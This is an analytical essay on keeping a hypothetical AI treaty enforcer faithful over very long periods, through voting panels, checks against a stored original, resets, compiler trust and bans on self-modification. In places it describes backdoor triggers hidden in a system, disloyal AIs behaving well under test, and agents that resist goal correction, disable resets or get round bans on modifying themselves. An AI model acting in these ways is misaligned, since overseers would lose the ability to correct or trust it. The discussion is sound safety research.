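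The closest test to an enforcer's work involved legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of the questions some model had the correct answer but the majority did not.

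The effect also appears outside multiple-choice questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), the judgments of five models sorting software packages were equivalent to about 1.6 independent evaluations.

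*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a floor for such panels. In its model, each judge's answer depends on a score made up of a shared part and a private part, and ρ is the correlation between two judges' scores. If each judge errs with probability q, the error of an ever larger panel approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) / √ρ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. For judges who each err in 10% of cases, the floor is 0.0025% if ρ is 0.1, 3.5% if ρ is 0.5, and 8.8% if ρ is 0.9. So a modest correlation does little harm, and a strong one removes most of the benefit of voting.

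### Briefing the copies differently

*AGI and Lock-in* proposes to make copies of one mind more independent by giving them different backgrounds. The enforcer would start many copies, present the evidence and arguments to each in a different order, let some of them advise on how to brief the others, and take the majority's view. The paper claims only that this could eliminate drift that is "effectively random".

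Suppose, in the example of A's star engine, that 60% of the possible briefings lead a copy to call it a weapon and 40% do not. If 101 copies each get a random briefing, the majority calls it a weapon about 98% of the time. The vote removes almost all the effect of chance in which briefing a copy gets, but it doesn't show that the engine is a weapon, since the 60% might come from a misleading phrase that appears in most of the briefings.

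If every copy reads the same archive of ten thousand rulings on mirrors before it votes, the archive may lead them all to the same wrong conclusion. This happened to most of the newer models in Menon and colleagues' experiment when they took over a drifted record. Because the error is systematic, presenting the material in different orders would probably not remove it, and the vote might well be unanimous. Leaving the old rulings out of some of the briefings would be a better test. If the copies without the rulings ban the mirror and the others allow it, the enforcer has learned that its precedents led the others to allow it.

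Disagreement is useful for this reason, and *AGI and Lock-in* treats disputes that the copies cannot resolve as a sign that the judges may have a systematic flaw or the case may be unclear. A and B could also require more than a bare majority before the enforcer fires. If eleven independent judges each err in 10% of cases, requiring nine votes to fire reduces the chance of attacking a harmless object to about five in 100 million, but lets 9% of real guns through. A bare majority gets either kind of case wrong 0.03% of the time. The better rule depends on whether A and B fear a mistaken attack more than a missed weapon.

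All these figures depend on the copies not influencing one another before they vote. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that the copies discuss the case first, but one copy could then persuade the others to make the same mistake it has made. The enforcer could record every vote before the discussion starts, but A and B would still have to check that copies meant to be isolated cannot exchange messages.

### Identical copies or different ones

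Eleven identical copies with the same briefing protect the ruling against faulty hardware and little else, because a digital program that receives the same input gives the same output, apart from any randomness built into it. If B finds a disguise that fools one copy, it fools all eleven. The advantage of identical copies is that A and B have to examine only one design.

A panel of eleven AIs could use eleven different designs instead of identical copies. Suppose each design has a 5% chance of having picked up the wrong goal in training, independently of the others. With identical copies, there is a 5% chance that the whole panel is wrong from the first day. With eleven designs, there is a 43% chance that at least one is wrong, but only about a six in a million chance that most of them are wrong.

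It is hard to establish that the designs fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical software needs. If there is a 1% chance that something in the treaty's wording or the training examples misleads all eleven designs, the chance that the panel is wrong is at least 1%.

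Models with different designs do seem to share fewer errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how well a compression program could use patterns shared by their raw text. This is meant to measure how similar the processes that produced the text are, regardless of its meaning. They also gave the models ten sets of unrelated test questions. The pairs that differed most by this measure had about half as many shared errors in excess of chance as the pairs that differed least. A and B might therefore choose their designs by measured difference, which would be better than choosing by manufacturer. But even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would produce, and the test covered questions with known answers, not treaty rulings.

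Judges of different designs, unlike identical copies, may never have held the same mandate. Suppose six of the eleven judges classify a weapon by what it can do, and five by what it is intended to do. A's mining laser with the large mirror is then a weapon by six votes to five. If one of the six wears out and its replacement takes the other view, the laser becomes legal. The treaty now means something else, even though no judge has drifted and no bit has changed. A and B would each have a reason to supply replacements that favor their side.

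A reasonable compromise is to use different designs for questions that A and B can check and identical copies for questions they can't. Separately built instruments and programs could work out where an object is and how wide its beam is, since tests can expose a design that gets these wrong. Copies of one stored mind, each briefed differently, could then decide whether the clause forbids the object. This keeps replacements from changing the meaning of "weapon", but every copy that votes will share any blind spot in the stored mind.

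## Periodic checks against a stored original

A vote compares the copies only with one another. If all eleven have come to treat a city-burning mirror as freight equipment, they will all approve it. To catch that error, A and B need to compare the copies with something that has not changed, such as a reference version (the original enforcer or interpreter, kept in storage). Error-correcting codes can keep the reference version intact for a very long time, but A and B still have to decide what to compare with it and how often.

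### Hashes, test cases and restarts

The check that takes the least computation is to compare hashes, which works well for the mandate, the reference version and programs that should never change. It is useless for the parts of the enforcer that learn, because an interpreter's hash will differ from the original whether it has studied one new ship design or turned against the treaty.

A and B can check the parts that learn by comparing behaviour. They store a set of test cases with the original's rulings and give the same cases to the interpreter in use. If it has learned to avoid accusing anyone, a case in which B has plainly hidden a gun in A's half will probably show it. However, the test finds only changes that affect an answer in the set, and no case in the set involves a machine invented after the set was written.

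When a new machine appears, A and B restart the stored original, have it judge the machine, and compare its ruling with the current interpreter's. Forethought's proposal for a lasting constitution relies on this check. It is the only one of these checks that covers cases nobody foresaw, but it takes a lot of work because the original must first learn what the case is about.

| What is wrong | Hashes | Test cases | Restarting the original |
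|---|---|---|---|
| The stored clause has lost a letter | found | found if an answer changes | found if the ruling changes |
| The interpreter has learned to avoid accusations | looks like ordinary learning | found if a test case brings it out | found if the new case brings it out |
| The interpreter allows a new kind of weapon | looks like ordinary learning | missed if the set has nothing similar | found if the original can understand the machine |
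| The original had the same fault from the start | missed | missed | missed |

### Chained and anchored checks

Suppose A and B replace their interpreter with an improved version every century. They use a chained check, in which they test each new version on 10,000 cases and accept it if at most ten of its answers (0.1%) differ from the previous version's. After a thousand replacements, or 100,000 years, all 10,000 answers could have changed, although every version passed.

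That is the worst case, in which each version changes ten answers that no earlier version had touched. If the changes fall at random and every answer is yes or no, some answers change back. With a chance q of changing at each replacement, the share of answers that differ from the original after n replacements is

(1 − (1 − 2q)ⁿ) / 2.

If each replacement independently has a 0.1% chance of flipping the answer to a yes-or-no question, the chance that the current answer differs from the original's is 43% after 1,000 replacements. After a few thousand it is close to 50%, so the original's answers have almost no influence on the current ones.

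An anchored check instead compares each version with the original. A version may then differ from the original on at most ten answers, whether there have been a thousand replacements or ten million. Two successive versions may differ from each other on up to twenty. The check adds almost no work because the original's answers are already in storage.

The limit has two weaknesses. First, the ten answers that may change could all concern mirrors that burn cities, so A and B should allow no changes on the cases they care about most. Second, the limit covers only cases that the original can judge. If, after a million years, only one in five of the machines crossing the border resembles anything in the test set, an interpreter could be wrong about all the others and still pass. A and B could add new cases, but someone must supply the right answers. If the interpreter on duty supplies them, the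 check on those cases is chained again.

The philosopher Derek Parfit drew a similar distinction about persons, which *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) takes up when discussing copies of minds. Parfit called direct psychological links "connectedness" and overlapping chains of such links "continuity". A woman of ninety may remember nothing of being four, but each day in between she remembered the day before, and that chain links her to the child. Continuity may be enough to make her the same person, but it is not enough for A and B, who want the enforcer of the year one billion to rule as the first one would have.

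### What resets remove and what they cost

A reset goes further than a check by returning the running system to an earlier stored state and discarding whatever it has learned since. Shulman, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, considered resets for detailed computer emulations of human brains. A fresh copy of the same saved state would replace each emulation after a short period of work, preventing what he called "ideological drift".

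Suppose the interpreter classifies any beam above a certain intensity as a weapon, and this threshold moves up or down at random by about 1% each century. Random steps partly cancel, so the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of their number. Without resets, the threshold has typically moved by a factor of nearly three after a million years, and by a factor of tens of trillions after a billion. With a reset every thousand years, it typically strays by only about 3%. If the threshold always moves upwards, as with the mirrors, it doubles in 7,000 years without resets, but with them it never rises more than about 10%.

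Resets help less against sudden drift. Suppose an interpreter has a one-in-a-million chance per year of turning against the treaty, however long it has been on duty. Resets don't lower this chance, so over a billion years it will happen about a thousand times. If A and B reset the interpreter every century, each episode lasts fifty years on average, so a disloyal interpreter is in charge only 0.005% of the time. But if one episode in a thousand ends with a conquest, or with the interpreter disabling the reset, the treaty has only a 37% chance of lasting a billion years. The enforcer should therefore have no control over the machinery that performs resets.

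Replacing the AI with a fresh copy makes it less competent, because the copy knows nothing about the ships, languages and borders of its day. Suppose a copy needs five years of study at first, plus one more for every thousand years since the signing. A and B can have it study while its predecessor serves, but after 95,000 years the study takes a century. A copy that has supposedly just been reset will then have been learning for a hundred years before its first ruling.

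For long jobs, Shulman suggests taking a new snapshot once the copy has acquired the knowledge it needs, and making later copies from that snapshot. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose that the institution also experiment to find the smallest change that gives a trusted system a new skill, and then test the result thoroughly. Later copies could then skip most of the study, but each new snapshot would build on the previous one, so small changes in goals could accumulate. A and B would have to keep the first state as well and test every later one against it.

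Resets can also help two powers that distrust each other. Shulman imagines treaty inspectors who work in joint teams, with copies from each side, and regularly revert to saved states. One power could then let inspectors into its shipyards without fearing that the other would learn its military secrets, because the inspectors would forget everything except any violations they reported.

The same forgetting makes slow cheating harder to detect. If B brings a gun into A's half in innocent-looking parts over three centuries, an inspector who is reset every century sees only about a third of them. The inspectors could pass on their records, but those records would contain the secrets that B wanted them to forget. The records could also pass on drift, as GPT-4o-mini's trading record did when newer models took it over.

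### Supervision by systems that have changed less

An enforcer cannot reset everything constantly and still act competently. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore suggest giving as little power as possible to systems that have acted and learned for a long time, and as much as possible to systems that have barely changed. For example, an inspection station that has worked among B's engineers for a century would propose actions, and a supervisor with much less experience would approve or reject them. The supervisor may not understand every proposal well enough to judge whether it is the best, but it could stop a catastrophic one, such as firing on a city. Similarly, every new research design would need approval from copies that spend far less time on the subject.

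The supervisors need a standard to judge by. If they use the central interpretation that the three authors favour, they can check whether a station can predict the centre's rulings and whether it wants to act on them. The first check has definite answers because the supervisors can put the same cases to the centre. For example, a station that predicted the ruling correctly in 98 cases out of 100 but acted on it in only 40 would have sound knowledge but faulty motives. A loyal station that meets an unfamiliar machine can also simply ask the centre for a ruling.

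However, a station that follows a centre that has drifted passes both checks. Central interpretation makes drift in individual stations easier to find, but it also makes comparing the centre with the reference version far more important.

The supervisors could also test loyalty by simulating crises and watching what a system does, but a disloyal system might behave well whenever it suspected a test. The paper argues that testers at least as capable as the system would notice any clue the system could notice, and could remove that clue. This holds if the enforcer never improves its AI technology. If it does, the paper suggests making small improvements and having several testers check each decision of the slightly stronger system.

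Testers cannot simulate every situation. A century-long test takes too long, and some signals are easy to recognise but practically impossible to produce. B could multiply two enormous prime numbers and hide the product in a station's program, with an instruction to change sides when it receives the two primes. The station can check the signal at once by multiplying them. But no known method would let A's testers recover primes of that size from the product on an ordinary computer, so the station would appear loyal in every test. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose putting a system under supervision whenever it meets an input that it could know to be unprecedented, and using tools that read its internal computations.

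Such tools would also help protect testers, who may themselves be corrupted by studying the material that corrupted a system. With good enough tools, a supervisor could watch a few parts of the system for signs of a changed goal without ever seeing the material. If that fails and only some of the testers are affected, the others could raise the alarm and have both the system and its testers reset.

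### Three signs of drift in the case of the laser

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give three reasons to suspect that new information has changed a system's values. A and B can apply all three to A's mining laser with the ten-metre mirror. The original interpreter called it a weapon, but a million years later the interpreter on duty clears it.

One sign is that the new ruling contradicts a rule stated so clearly that any sensible listener would notice. If A and B had written that any device able to melt a hull at 1,000 kilometres is a weapon, the new ruling would plainly break the treaty. But their clause does not define "weapon", so this test finds no contradiction.

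Another sign is that a less-informed version of the system, such as the stored original, is confident that the later version's reasoning breaks a rule nobody wanted broken, after hearing a short but faithful summary of it. Suppose the summary is, "A may keep a laser in B's half that can melt a ship, because such lasers are now common." The original would very likely object. But suppose B's ships now have hulls that reflect nearly all of the beam. If the summary mentioned the hulls, the original might agree, and it would be right to. Both summaries are accurate, so the result of the check depends on which facts a summary must include to count as faithful.

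One proposal is to have limited AI systems search for accurate summaries that would make a less-informed version of the interpreter reject a ruling. A drifted interpreter would struggle to pass this test, but a sound one might too. For example, a machine that pushes a comet away from B's capital could also push one towards it, so an accurate summary could make the machine sound terrible. A rejection is therefore a good reason to investigate the ruling, but not to overturn it straight away.

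The last sign is that the ruling depends on something the judges consider irrelevant, such as the order of the arguments. Suppose A and B wake twenty copies of the original. Ten hear about mining first and the beam second, and they allow the laser by eight votes to two. The other ten hear the same facts in the opposite order and ban it by eight to two.

This may not be drift, though. If the original never settled whether to judge a machine by what it can do or by what it is intended for, its copies might have split in the same way in the first year. A and B could find out by running this experiment when they sign the treaty and storing the result. If the copies split then, the treaty has a gap that the laser exposed. If they all banned the laser in either order, something in the later briefings has made their judgement less stable.

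One kind of change escapes all these tests. Suppose every accurate briefing must mention that ordinary ships now carry far stronger beams, and this fact leads every copy to approve the laser, whatever the order of the briefing. The ruling breaks no explicit rule, the copies agree, and a fair summary also persuades the less-informed version. Judged by what the original would conclude once it understood the facts, the AI's goals haven't drifted, yet A and B might have been appalled by the ruling on the day they signed.

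### Ignorance, exposure and the briefing

The main objection to restarting the original is that it cannot judge a changed world without study, and that study may change its judgement.

This problem gets worse the more the copy must learn. Suppose that a copy without any study gets half of all hard cases wrong through ignorance, and that each year of study halves this error but adds a 0.1% chance of distorting the copy's judgement. Two years of study leave a total error of about 12.7%. Eight years reduce it to about 1%, but after that the added distortion outweighs the gain in knowledge, and thirty years give about 3%. Now suppose the world has changed so much that halving the ignorance takes ten years. The total error is then lowest after about fifty years of study, at 6.6%. The stored original therefore becomes less useful with age, even if every bit of it is intact.

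Giving many copies different briefings and letting them vote would allow longer study with little downside, but it cannot remove distortion caused by the choice of what goes into every briefing.

Somebody has to choose which pages go into the briefing. If the archive holds ten billion pages and a copy can read 100,000, the briefing can include only one page in every 100,000. The interpreter on duty knows the archive best, but if it writes the briefing and has drifted, it can choose the evidence used to judge it. Letting some of the copies advise on the briefings helps, although the first advisers also need a briefing before they can say what is missing.

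As in court, A and B could each write a briefing and correct the other's. That would work as long as they disagree about the laser. If both have come to depend on powerful lasers, neither has a reason to emphasize what the beams do to ships. They could then amend the clause, if it can be amended, but they may prefer to reinterpret it quietly. Drawing some of the pages at random would limit everyone's influence over which pages are selected, but not over what the archive contains. If earlier interpreters recorded a city-burning mirror as "freight equipment, large", a randomly selected page will repeat that description.

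The best protection I can see is to store measurements alongside rulings. The original already understands optics, so given the laser's power, wavelength and mirror width, it can calculate how intense the beam is at any distance. It then needs to learn only what ships' hulls can withstand, which takes a few pages. A's star engine is much harder, because the original may have to learn new physics before it can interpret the measurements.

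### Who checks the checker

All of these comparisons depend on programs that load the original, compute the hashes and report the differences. Someone could tamper with those programs, and reading their code would not necessarily reveal it, as Thompson showed in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984).

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into an executable, which the computer runs. The C compiler is itself written in C, so each version translates the next. Thompson used a small example to show what can pass between versions. He wanted the compiler to accept a new symbol for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. He wrote the number into the source code, compiled it, and then replaced the number with the symbol. The source code now defined the symbol as itself, but it still worked because the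 existing executable contained the number and put it into every compiler it built. The same could happen to "weapon". If every interpreter learns the word from the one before, the written definition can stay the same while the word's meaning depends on what earlier interpreters passed down, which nobody can read.

Thompson then used this to hide an attack. He changed the compiler so that, whenever it translated the program that checks passwords, it added a password of his own. A second change made it recognise its own source code and insert both changes again. After compiling the altered source once, he could delete both changes from it. The source would then look normal, but recompiling it with the corrupted compiler would produce another corrupted compiler. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, reports that Thompson used the attack successfully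 on another group at Bell Labs, who never detected it.

B's engineers could undermine the treaty by supplying a rigged compiler for the program that compares the current interpreter with the original. A's engineers could read every line of the program's source code and find nothing wrong, yet the compiled program would report "no difference" whenever the interpreter had started to favour B.

Wheeler points out that rebuilding the compiler with itself doesn't show that it is uncorrupted, because a corrupted compiler also reproduces itself. Random test programs are extremely unlikely to include the one that triggers the attack.

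The method that works, diverse double-compiling, relies on a second compiler. It began as a short online posting by Henry Spencer in 1998, and Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, gave it a formal proof. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler is supposed to have compiled itself, the steps are these:

1. Translate the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler. The resulting program has different bits from the suspect executable but should do the same job.
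2. Use this new program to translate the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect executable, bit for bit.

If the suspect compiler has no hidden code, it and the program from step 1 follow the same source code, so they must produce identical output from identical input. If it does have hidden code, the result of step 2 lacks that code and the comparison fails. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one that was deliberately corrupted.

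The second compiler can be slow or even malicious, provided that this does not affect the result, but it must not contain the same hidden code. Knight and Leveson's finding that independent programmers make the same mistakes is less of a threat here than it was to voting because, Wheeler argues, two compilers are extremely unlikely to acquire the same self-copying attack by accident. An attacker would have to corrupt both on purpose, without knowing which second compiler the defender will choose. Wheeler compares a passed test to evidence in court. Passing with more compilers strengthens the evidence but never amounts to a mathematical proof.

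Wheeler also describes an attack that gets past a defender who checks only the first and last versions. An attacker puts hidden code into the source of version 2 and removes it from the source of version 3. Version 3's source then looks clean, but the corrupted version 2 has compiled it. The safest defence is to test every version before it builds anything, and the next best is to test at unpredictable times. The same applies to interpreters that train their successors, since reading only the first and latest training instructions would miss a change that somebody made and withdrew in between.

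The essay that proposed AI enforcement as a way out of the Thucydides trap concedes that every means of verification must itself be verified. Diverse double-compiling partly resolves this regress for A and B, because each can write its own second compiler in secret and so doesn't have to trust the other's tools. Each still has to trust its own chips, and Wheeler warns that the method is hard to apply to hardware because there is no easy way to establish that two chips are identical.

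A more basic limit is that the method shows only that an executable matches its source code, not that the source code is any good. For a neural network, the nearest equivalent to source code is the training recipe, meaning the data, the program and the random numbers that produced the weights. If training were exactly repeatable, A and B could each run the recipe on their own machines and compare the weights. A match would show that nobody had altered the weights after training, but A and B would still have to judge from the recipe what goals it produces.

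Reading the training data may not be enough for that. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments by Cloud and colleagues in which a "teacher" model, told to be obsessed with cats, continued sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes became fond of cats too, although the data never mentioned them. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also pick up traits related to the teacher's. So if a drifted interpreter wrote its successor's training material, that material might pass on the drift even if inspectors found nothing wrong with it. Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. The first paper attributes it to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The experiments also concern training, so they do not show that a frozen original would pick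 up a trait by reading a briefing.

### The ethics of resetting minds

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman warn that resets and supervision suppress every kind of change, including changes that come from reflection and that many people would welcome. If a copy of the interpreter thinks for fifty years and concludes that the treaty is unjust to the people living under it, the next reset erases that conclusion along with any drift.

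They also say that frequent resets, and some of the tests, would raise severe ethical problems if anyone applied them to human minds, and that AI systems may matter morally too. If A and B wake eleven copies of the original for one hard case a year and delete them afterwards, they will have deleted eleven billion minds after a billion years. The authors think it may be possible to design AI systems that this treatment does not harm, but they do not say how to tell.

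How bad deletion is depends partly on what counts as survival. Shulman notes that on some views, deleting a copy and replacing it with one saved the night before is no worse than waking up with no memory of an evening. He cites a survey of philosophers on a related case, in which a machine destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. He also expects that some minds would accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier may accept death. A and B could choose such a mind as their original, though its consent would be less reassuring if they had designed it to consent.

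*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) says that a morally acceptable course of AI development should avoid two dangers: creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity, and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration. By using resets, A and B would reduce the first danger but may increase the second. They could store each dismissed copy instead of deleting it, but it is unclear whether that would be any better for a mind that nobody runs again.

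## Bans on self-modification

Checks against a stored original detect a change only after it has happened. A and B could instead try to prevent changes by building an enforcer that cannot or will not modify itself. Self-modification includes changing its own goal, code, learned parameters or memory, as well as building a successor that differs from it. A ban on only one of these would still allow the others.

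| The ban covers only | What the enforcer can still do | How drift could enter |
|---|---|---|
| the goal | learn, rewrite its code, build successors | the clause stays the same, but the concepts that interpret it change |
| the code | retrain its parameters, keep notes | a neural network's program mostly multiplies stored numbers, and training changes the numbers |
| the learned parameters | read its own records before each ruling | old rulings influence new ones, as happened to the trading agents |
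| the memory | retrain its parameters on each case | lessons from past cases end up in the parameters |
| the design of successors | improve itself piece by piece | after enough small improvements, nothing of the original is left |

If A and B ban all five, they get a frozen system, much like the stored original, that they wake for each case and then shut down. It cannot drift between cases, but someone still has to brief it on each one.

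The categories also overlap. A fixed program can carry out instructions stored in its memory, so a ban on changing code achieves little if the enforcer may write anything to memory.

### Why an AI might protect its goal

A and B may not need to ban changes to the goal if the enforcer would refuse to make them anyway. Omohundro (2007) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all sufficiently advanced goal-seeking systems will protect their goals unless their designers prevent it. He reasons that a system judges a change by its current goal. Suppose the enforcer considers replacing the clause with the goal of maximising trade between A and B. It predicts that its future self would let guns through as freight, which is terrible by its current goal, so it keeps the clause.

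Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives three exceptional cases in which a system may change its own goals. The system may have a goal that refers to its own stored goal, such as wanting the stored value to be zero. It may delete parts of a goal that takes up a lot of storage, if it expects never to need them. It may also adopt a desire for revenge even at a loss to itself, and show this to its enemies to deter them. The first case has little practical importance, but the second could matter if the mandate is a whole stored mind, and the third could tempt any enforcer that has to deter two great powers.

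*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) suggests another exception, in which a defeated system would accept a goal that keeps part of the original rather than be destroyed. If B gained the upper hand and threatened to erase an enforcer devoted to the clause, the enforcer might agree to a version that allowed B a few guns.

Omohundro calls preventing self-improvement "a hopeless task", and his argument counts against the other four bans. Better code would help the enforcer uphold the clause, so a ban on better code is an obstacle to its goal, and he expects a capable system to look for ways around it. He thinks giving the system a revulsion to changing its own code would not help much, because it might build a separate agent to do the forbidden computation, or add a new software layer on top of the old one and make its changes there.

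That may be too strong for a system whose makers include the ban in its goal and define it broadly. But the enforcer then has to interpret the ban as well as the clause. It must decide, for example, whether a program that helps a telescope recognise warships is a successor, and whether a faster way of sorting old rulings is a change of code. The interpreter could gradually allow larger "repairs", just as it allowed stronger mirrors.

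### Which agents leave their goals alone

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized Omohundro's argument and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. In their model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the policy (the rule for choosing actions) or the utility function that the agent will use at the next step. The agent can make any modification at any time.

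The agent assigns each step a value between 0 and 1 and adds up these values, multiplying each by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. With γ at 0.99 and one step a year, a perfect future is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99), or 100. If honest enforcement scores 0.9 a year, its total is 90. The enforcer could instead change its utility function so that every outcome counts as 1. It would then have no reason to do anything, and the treaty would score only 0.2 a year by the original utility function.

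| Kind of agent | How it judges the future | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hedonistic | by the utility function it will have then | 90 | 100 | changes it |
| ignorant | by its present utility function, assuming that its present policy continues | 90 | 90 | indifferent, so may change it by accident |
| realistic | by its present utility function, allowing for how its modified self would act | 90 | 20 | keeps it |

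Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts acts optimally by the original utility function. An earlier paper, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), reached a similar conclusion for agents that modify themselves only when they expect a strict gain. The newer theorem also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

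The proof relies on the strong assumptions that the agent always finds the best action and knows what each modification would do to it. It also assumes that neither the agent's utility function nor its beliefs about how the world responds depend on the modifications. The theorem covers only changes to the agent, so a realistic enforcer might still tamper with its telescopes if its utility function rewarded a sky that looked free of guns.

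The definition of self-modification matters even more for A and B. Everitt and colleagues treat a policy as a rule that determines the agent's next action from its whole history. By this definition, an ordinary learning algorithm does not modify itself, because it follows one rule while its behaviour changes with experience. An enforcer that learned to clear city-burning mirrors might therefore never have modified itself in their sense.

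A realistic agent also protects a goal that its designers got wrong. If A and B found a mistake in the clause and tried to correct it, the enforcer would resist, because it would judge the correction by its present goal and treat it as damage. A and B could avoid this by making the goal "uphold the treaty as A and B have jointly amended it". An amendment would then change what the treaty requires without changing the enforcer's goal, but the enforcer would need a very secure way to tell a real amendment from a forged or coerced one.

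### Why wanting to keep a goal is not enough

An enforcer motivated to keep its goal can still lose it, because protecting a goal also takes skill. The enforcer may not recognize drift caused by learning as a change to its goal, and once the goal has drifted, the same motivation leads it to protect the new one.

Even small imperfections in decision-making can be enough. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, took the model of Everitt and colleagues and let the agent choose actions that fall short of the best by up to a small amount ε. In the worst case, the value it has lost by step t, compared with the same agent without self-modification, is

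ε / γ^(t − 1),

up to the maximum of 1 / (1 − γ). The loss grows exponentially because the agent discounts the future.

With γ = 0.99 again and an ε of 0.001, a thousandth of one perfect year, an enforcer may accept a change that would make it useless from about 1,150 years onwards. The loss would be worth 100 at that point, but discounting reduces it to about 0.001 today, which is within the permitted error. If the enforcer discounted by one part in a million a year instead of one in a hundred, the collapse would have to be about 21 million years away to fall within the same error.

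Other imperfections do less harm. Tětek and colleagues find that if the agent always chooses the action it judges best, but has a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or the wrong discount factor, the possible loss does not grow with time. If the utility function is off by at most ε, the loss is at most 2ε / (1 − γ), or 0.2 out of 100 in the example.

These are worst cases, and the paper does not claim that a typical agent would do so badly. It also assumes that nobody can correct the agent from outside. The lesson for A and B is to avoid an enforcer that discounts the future, though the sums would then have to cover a finite span, such as a billion years, instead of an infinite future.

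### A billion changes

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a more general argument in a passage that Tomasik quotes. He says that if every self-modification carries its own independent chance of failure, an AI that makes a billion of them in a row is practically certain to go wrong. The actual probability depends on the risk per change, and can be calculated with the survival formula by counting changes instead of years. If each change has a one-in-a-billion chance of ruining the enforcer's goal, the chance of at least one failure in a billion changes is 63%.

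A and B could reduce this risk by making fewer changes. One change per century adds up to ten million changes in a billion years. If each carries a one-in-a-billion risk, the total risk is about 1%. This is a good argument for banning unnecessary upgrades, even if a complete ban is impractical.

The argument assumes that every change carries the same risk and that failures are independent. If the enforcer gets better at checking its changes, so that the chance of failure is 1% for the first, 0.1% for the second, 0.01% for the third and so on, the total risk never exceeds about 1.1%. Failures may also have a common cause. If there is a 1% chance that the method of checking is unsound, and a sound method never lets a bad change through, the total risk is 1% whether the enforcer makes one change or a billion. Shared errors are the main weakness of a voting panel, but they do less damage than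 independent errors in a long series of changes that must all succeed.

Yudkowsky therefore wants a method whose errors do not accumulate, and he thinks mathematical proof may be one. If the axioms are true, every theorem derived from them is true, no matter how many there are. Each statistical test, however, has some chance of missing a fault, so the risk grows with the number of tests.

### Proving each change safe

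The best-known design of this kind is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), this means proving that switching to the new program now has a higher expected utility than continuing to search and perhaps switching to something else later. Any rewrite that meets this condition is the best available, by the machine's own axioms and utility function.

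A Gödel machine can also rewrite its utility function, but only if it can prove that the change is useful according to the current one. If it finds no proof, it stays as it is. A Gödel machine that enforced the treaty would therefore be more likely to stagnate than to drift, as long as its axioms described the world correctly.

Such a system runs into difficulty when it builds a successor that will find its own proofs. Suppose both use the proof system T, and the successor will fire at an object only if T proves that firing is safe. Before building the successor, the enforcer has to establish that this rule is reliable, so it needs T to prove statements of the form "if T proves that firing at this object is safe, then it is safe".

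Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, blocks this. Let P be any statement. If T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", then T can already prove P. The proof is short:

1. Logicians can construct a sentence S that means "if T proves S, then P".
2. If T proves S, it can also prove that it has done so, and from these two results it can prove P. T can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves "if T proves S, then T proves P".
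3. By assumption, T proves "if T proves P, then P". Together with step 2, this gives "if T proves S, then P".
4. But that is S. T has therefore proved S, and by step 2 it can prove P.

So unless T can already prove that firing at an object is safe, the enforcer cannot show that its successor's proof about that object would be reliable. It would have to check every ruling in advance, including those on machines nobody has invented, and would then have little need for a successor.

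An enforcer can avoid this problem by giving its successor a weaker proof system, which the stronger system can verify. But the successor must then build something weaker still. If the first enforcer starts with a thousand levels of strength and each handover uses up one, handing over once a century will exhaust them in 100,000 years.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, call an agent "tiling" if it approves the construction of very similar agents with the same goals, so that the pattern repeats. They found technical ways to avoid the obstacle and extended them to partly unknown deterministic environments. They call their extension to uncertain environments "very crude". They left open how an agent with limited computing power should decide, and considered Schmidhuber's condition for switching programs underspecified.

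Uncertainty is harder to handle because new facts can change a probability but don't invalidate a proof. In a purely logical design, an untrusted program can suggest changes and a simple, trusted one can check the proofs. This arrangement fails when the checker has only probabilities. It might rate a new ship-recogniser as 99.99% safe, then lower that to 60% when someone points out a kind of hull it had not considered.

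Probabilistic reasoning also helps. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) note Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for it. They also sketch some theorems for agents that maximise expected utility and use updateless decision theory, which means that the agents do what they would have wanted to commit to before they knew which situation they would face.

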